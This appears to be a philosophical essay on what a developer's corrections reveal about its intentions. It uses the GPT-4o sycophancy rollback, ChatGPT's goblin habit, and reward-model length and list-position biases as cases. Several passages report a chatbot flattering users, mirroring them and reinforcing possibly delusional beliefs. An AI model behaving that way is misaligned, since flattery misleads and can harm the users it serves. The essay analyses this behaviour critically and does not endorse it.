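A developer may also give in to public pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o rollback followed complaints from users. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then brought it back after more complaints. If a company reverses itself whenever enough people object, its reversals are better evidence of what its customers want than of what it planned. But a company can also discover a fault through complaints.

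A developer might shorten answers to save money, because every extra token takes computing power. It could believe that long answers are better and still decide not to pay for them. The kind of text it cuts would be some evidence of its motive. A developer saving money could cut useful detail along with padding, but one correcting a length bias should shorten the repetitive tomato answer and keep the two extra facts in the useful one. Which customers get shorter answers would also be evidence. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so long answers cost the company money, while business customers who pay by the token cover the cost themselves. A company that shortened answers only for subscribers would probably be trying to save money.

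The last possibility is that the company never had a single view, and one team overruled another. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that managers went ahead because they prioritized engagement. If this was the April update, the report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though a different team may have given the warning. On this account, the rollback might only mean that the team overruled in April had prevailed by May.

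### Whose intention counts inside a company

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have its own beliefs and intentions, and that we can't always find them by counting its members' opinions. Suppose three managers have agreed to block a release if the model flatters people too much and that fault is serious enough to justify blocking it.

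| | Does it flatter too much? | Is that serious enough? | Block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the managers think the model flatters too much, and most think that flattering too much would be serious enough to block release, but most also vote to release it. The group's judgments are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They conclude that a group needs some procedure for keeping its commitments consistent, even if the procedure sometimes commits it to a conclusion most of its members reject.

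If a company's intentions are the commitments it adopts as a company, then a few testers' unease about GPT-4o wasn't OpenAI's intention, and neither was a manager's enthusiasm for engagement. The Model Spec is a better candidate because OpenAI adopted it as a company. But releasing the update was also a company decision, so in April 2025 OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy and had approved a model that broke it. Its response shows which commitment it upheld, since it kept the rule and called the release a mistake.

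### How far a correction changes the odds

A correction can be good evidence, though not proof, that a tendency was disowned, meaning that the developer's aims already ruled it out when the model learned it, even if nobody had noticed it yet. In an invented example, half of a model's learned tendencies are disowned and half are intended. The developer eventually corrects 60% of the disowned ones, but also removes 20% of the intended ones for reasons such as cost or complaints.

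Out of 200 tendencies, the developer then corrects 60 of the 100 disowned ones and 20 of the 100 intended ones. So 60 of the 80 corrected tendencies, or 75%, were disowned. Of the 120 that it leaves alone, 40 were disowned, or 33%. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{disowned} \mid \text{corrected})}{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{corrected})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3$$

The correction triples the odds that the developer disowns the tendency, whatever those odds were before. If we had good reason to think the developer intended a tendency, and put the chance that it disowned the tendency at only 10%, a correction would raise that chance to 25%.

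The result depends on how the developer behaves, as these variations show, all starting from even odds:

| Situation | Corrected if disowned | Corrected if intended | Chance it was disowned, after a correction | Chance it was disowned, with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Developer knows about it and can fix it cheaply | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
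| Developer rarely notices it or can't afford to fix it | 6% | 2% | 75% | 49% |
| Public is angry about it | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

If a developer corrects a tendency after it angers the public, the correction is almost no evidence of what the developer intended, because the developer would probably have removed the tendency even if it had wanted it.

When the developer rarely notices a tendency or doesn't have the resources to fix it, the absence of a correction barely changes the odds that the tendency was intended. OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, when it found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It didn't consider the numbers alarming and didn't find the cause for several months. Someone who noticed the goblins that winter and saw OpenAI do nothing might have wrongly concluded that the company liked them.

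The habit persisted after OpenAI decided to remove it. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model also tended to mention goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. Outsiders may also never hear about a correction. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and a company could likewise fix a bias without announcing it.

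### Evidence that strengthens or weakens the inference

Several facts about a correction help to separate a disowned tendency from the rival explanations:

- A written rule from before the correction is evidence that the developer hadn't just changed its mind.
- The developer's stated reason matters, especially if it is specific and was on record before anyone complained.
- Giving up a tendency that user metrics favored suggests that the developer was applying some other standard.
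- If the change lasts after the complaints die down, pressure is a less likely explanation.
- If the developer leaves similar biases alone despite knowing about them, it may have objected to the publicity and not to the bias.

These facts can be combined. Suppose developers have an earlier written rule against 80% of the disowned tendencies they correct and against 20% of the intended ones. If the odds that a tendency was disowned start at 3 to 1, finding such a rule would multiply them by 4, to 12 to 1, which raises the chance from 75% to 92%. But it would be wrong to keep multiplying for every item on the list, because the items aren't independent. The same company writes the rule and states the reason, and if it wants to look principled it will make them match.

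**The GPT-4o rollback.** OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was already about two months old when the update came out, which is strong evidence that the rollback did not reflect a change of mind. The evidence from user metrics is mixed, because OpenAI withdrew the update despite a favorable A/B test, but by then users were complaining loudly.

The change has mostly lasted. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. A study from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs. But OpenAI has also remained under pressure. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from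 GPT-4o, so a company that cared only about its legal position might have made the same changes.

Even OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o are in dispute. The official reason was that fewer people were using the model. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

OpenAI may also have tolerated a milder form of the problem. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. If he meant more than the April update, OpenAI had left the same fault in place in at least one earlier version. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI disowned the extreme flattery of late April, but weaker evidence that it had disowned all milder flattery.

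A penalty on long answers is much weaker evidence of what a developer intended. OpenAI has asked in writing for succinct answers, and people often vote for longer ones, so a developer that shortens its answers may be giving up votes to follow its own standard. But shorter answers also save money. A flat penalty per token applies equally to padding and useful detail, so it doesn't show which one the developer objected to. OpenAI's objection to the unexplained answer "about 100" is more informative, because a company that cared only about cost would have no reason to ask for a longer reply.

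A correction can also create a tendency that nobody wanted. For example, when developers overcorrected for wordiness, their reward models began to give long correct answers lower scores. The correction clearly doesn't show that those developers intended this result.

Fein and colleagues discovered that reward models prefer some positions in a list. Nobody had corrected this bias, and the models' developers may not have known about it. Even if they never do anything about it, we can be fairly confident that they didn't intend it, because it is hard to think of any reason to prefer an option for being second in a list. This argument wouldn't work for length, because a developer could have good reasons for wanting longer answers.

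### Releasing a model with a known flaw

Until May 2025, OpenAI tested its models for hallucination and deception mostly to track their progress, and rarely to decide whether to block a release. It therefore released models that it knew would sometimes make things up. Had it accepted those false statements as part of the models' intended behavior?

*Intention* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) describes a case that supports counting a known flaw as intended. A man earns money by pumping water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He doesn't want or plan to hurt the people inside, but he poisons them intentionally. A developer that knows about a flaw, weighs it against the benefits of a release and goes ahead is in a similar position. It could have waited, and users receive the false statements the flaw produces whether or not the developer regrets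 them.

The best reply is that knowingly causing something differs from aiming at it. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes intentions as plans that people tend to stick to and that guide their choice of means. A developer that intended false statements would look for ways to produce them and would be disappointed if the next model were more accurate. OpenAI measured hallucinations in order to reduce them. Every available model also had flaws, so the company could only release one of them or release nothing. *Contrastive Intentions* argues that we always intend an action in contrast to some alternative. On that view, OpenAI could have intended to release the new model rather than keep the old one without intending everything the new model did.

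In the doctrine of double effect, the same distinction helps determine when causing harm is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber needs the deaths to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber is attacking a military target and expects the deaths as a side effect. If all the civilians had left town the night before, the tactical bomber's plan would still work and the terror bomber's would fail.

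We can ask the same question about a flaw in a chatbot. If the false statements disappeared and nothing else changed, OpenAI would have a better product. The effect of removing flattery is less clear. The Decoder reports that people inside OpenAI regarded GPT-4o as an engine of growth, that the share of users who came back each day or week had become the decisive measure of success, and that the model owed its popularity largely to mirroring and encouraging people. If the company's growth depended on flattery, and managers knew it, then flattery was closer to a means than to a side effect. This doesn't establish that anyone chose flattery for that purpose, since managers may have seen that people kept coming back and not asked why.

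Some harms are so closely tied to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them, a related difficulty that philosophers call the problem of closeness. Encouraging a user who has a bad idea may be the same act as encouraging the idea, so a developer who wants the chatbot to be encouraging can't easily claim that encouraging the bad idea was only a side effect.

Disapproval may also affect our judgment of these cases. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. Critics of OpenAI may therefore be too quick to conclude that it meant to flatter people, while nobody is likely to conclude that it meant to promote goblins.

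A developer that knowingly releases a flawed model has accepted the flaw for the time being and is responsible for its effects. The flaw is still not part of the intended behavior as long as the developer keeps treating each instance as a failure. But this defense gets weaker with time. The double-effect entry cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee harm as a side effect must accept some burden themselves to keep it small. OpenAI offers to accept such a burden by promising to let these flaws block a release. A developer that passes over an easy fix in version after version can hardly claim that it is only tolerating the flaw.

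### Whether there was anything to disown before the correction

Some people may doubt that the developer had any intention about the behavior before correcting it. On this view, the developer decides what it wants when it makes the correction, so the earlier behavior didn't conflict with any intention it had.

The goblins are a good example of this view, because probably no one at OpenAI had an opinion about goblins in metaphors before 2025. On Bratman's account, plans usually have such gaps, and people fill them in as circumstances change. The view also fits Coyne's extension model, because overruling raters could be how the developer decides what it wants.

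Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopper and a detective, which helps separate two things a developer could be doing. The shopper fills a basket from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what is in it. When a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A developer that changes its model to fit a rule it already had is acting like the shopper, and one that rewrites the rule to fit the model is closer to the detective. On the opposing view, the developer is like a shopper without a list, who takes something out of the basket and only then writes down that he didn't want it.

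OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was already public when it released the GPT-4o update, so the update broke the rule on the day it came out, before anyone decided to withdraw it. The opposing view, that the correction itself settles what the developer intended, makes it hard to say what OpenAI got wrong. If the company had no relevant intention until it began the rollback, the model wasn't failing to do what OpenAI wanted during the three days before. The view also implies that a company that cut long answers purely to save money never intended them, even if it had spent a year training the model to write them.

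Part of the view's appeal may come from confusing intention with responsibility, since what a developer does later can affect its responsibility for what happened earlier. In *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter French (1984) discusses an Air New Zealand plane that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed the route in the plane's computer without telling the crew. A Royal Commission blamed the airline's administrative procedures, which relied on spoken instructions. The airline kept those procedures even after the Commission's report, and French argues that its refusal to change them made it morally responsible for the crash, though nobody had intended one.

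He contrasts this with the Sharp Corporation of Australia, which falsely advertised that a standards body had approved its microwave ovens. Its technical staff would have known the claim was false, but nobody had asked them. Sharp then required technical staff to check its advertisements, and French thinks this was enough to clear the company of moral responsibility.

French adds that nothing a company does later can make an earlier act intentional at the time. The reverse should also hold, so a correction can't make a tendency unintended if the developer wanted it when it trained the model. OpenAI's failure to act on the goblins in November is weak evidence of what it had wanted. But under French's principle, if the goblins had been harmful, each month of inaction after that would have made OpenAI more responsible for them.

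The opposing view is right about some tendencies, because developers don't have a rule for everything. OpenAI asked for playful language in the Nerdy prompt, so a goblin in a Nerdy answer was arguably what it had requested, and it made a new decision when it objected to the number of goblins. Goblins in other users' answers are different, because those users hadn't chosen the style and OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using it. The minor fact in the long tomato answer is more like the Nerdy goblin. A developer that has asked only for "succinct" answers hasn't yet decided whether that fact is worth the reading time, so cutting it later would be a new decision.
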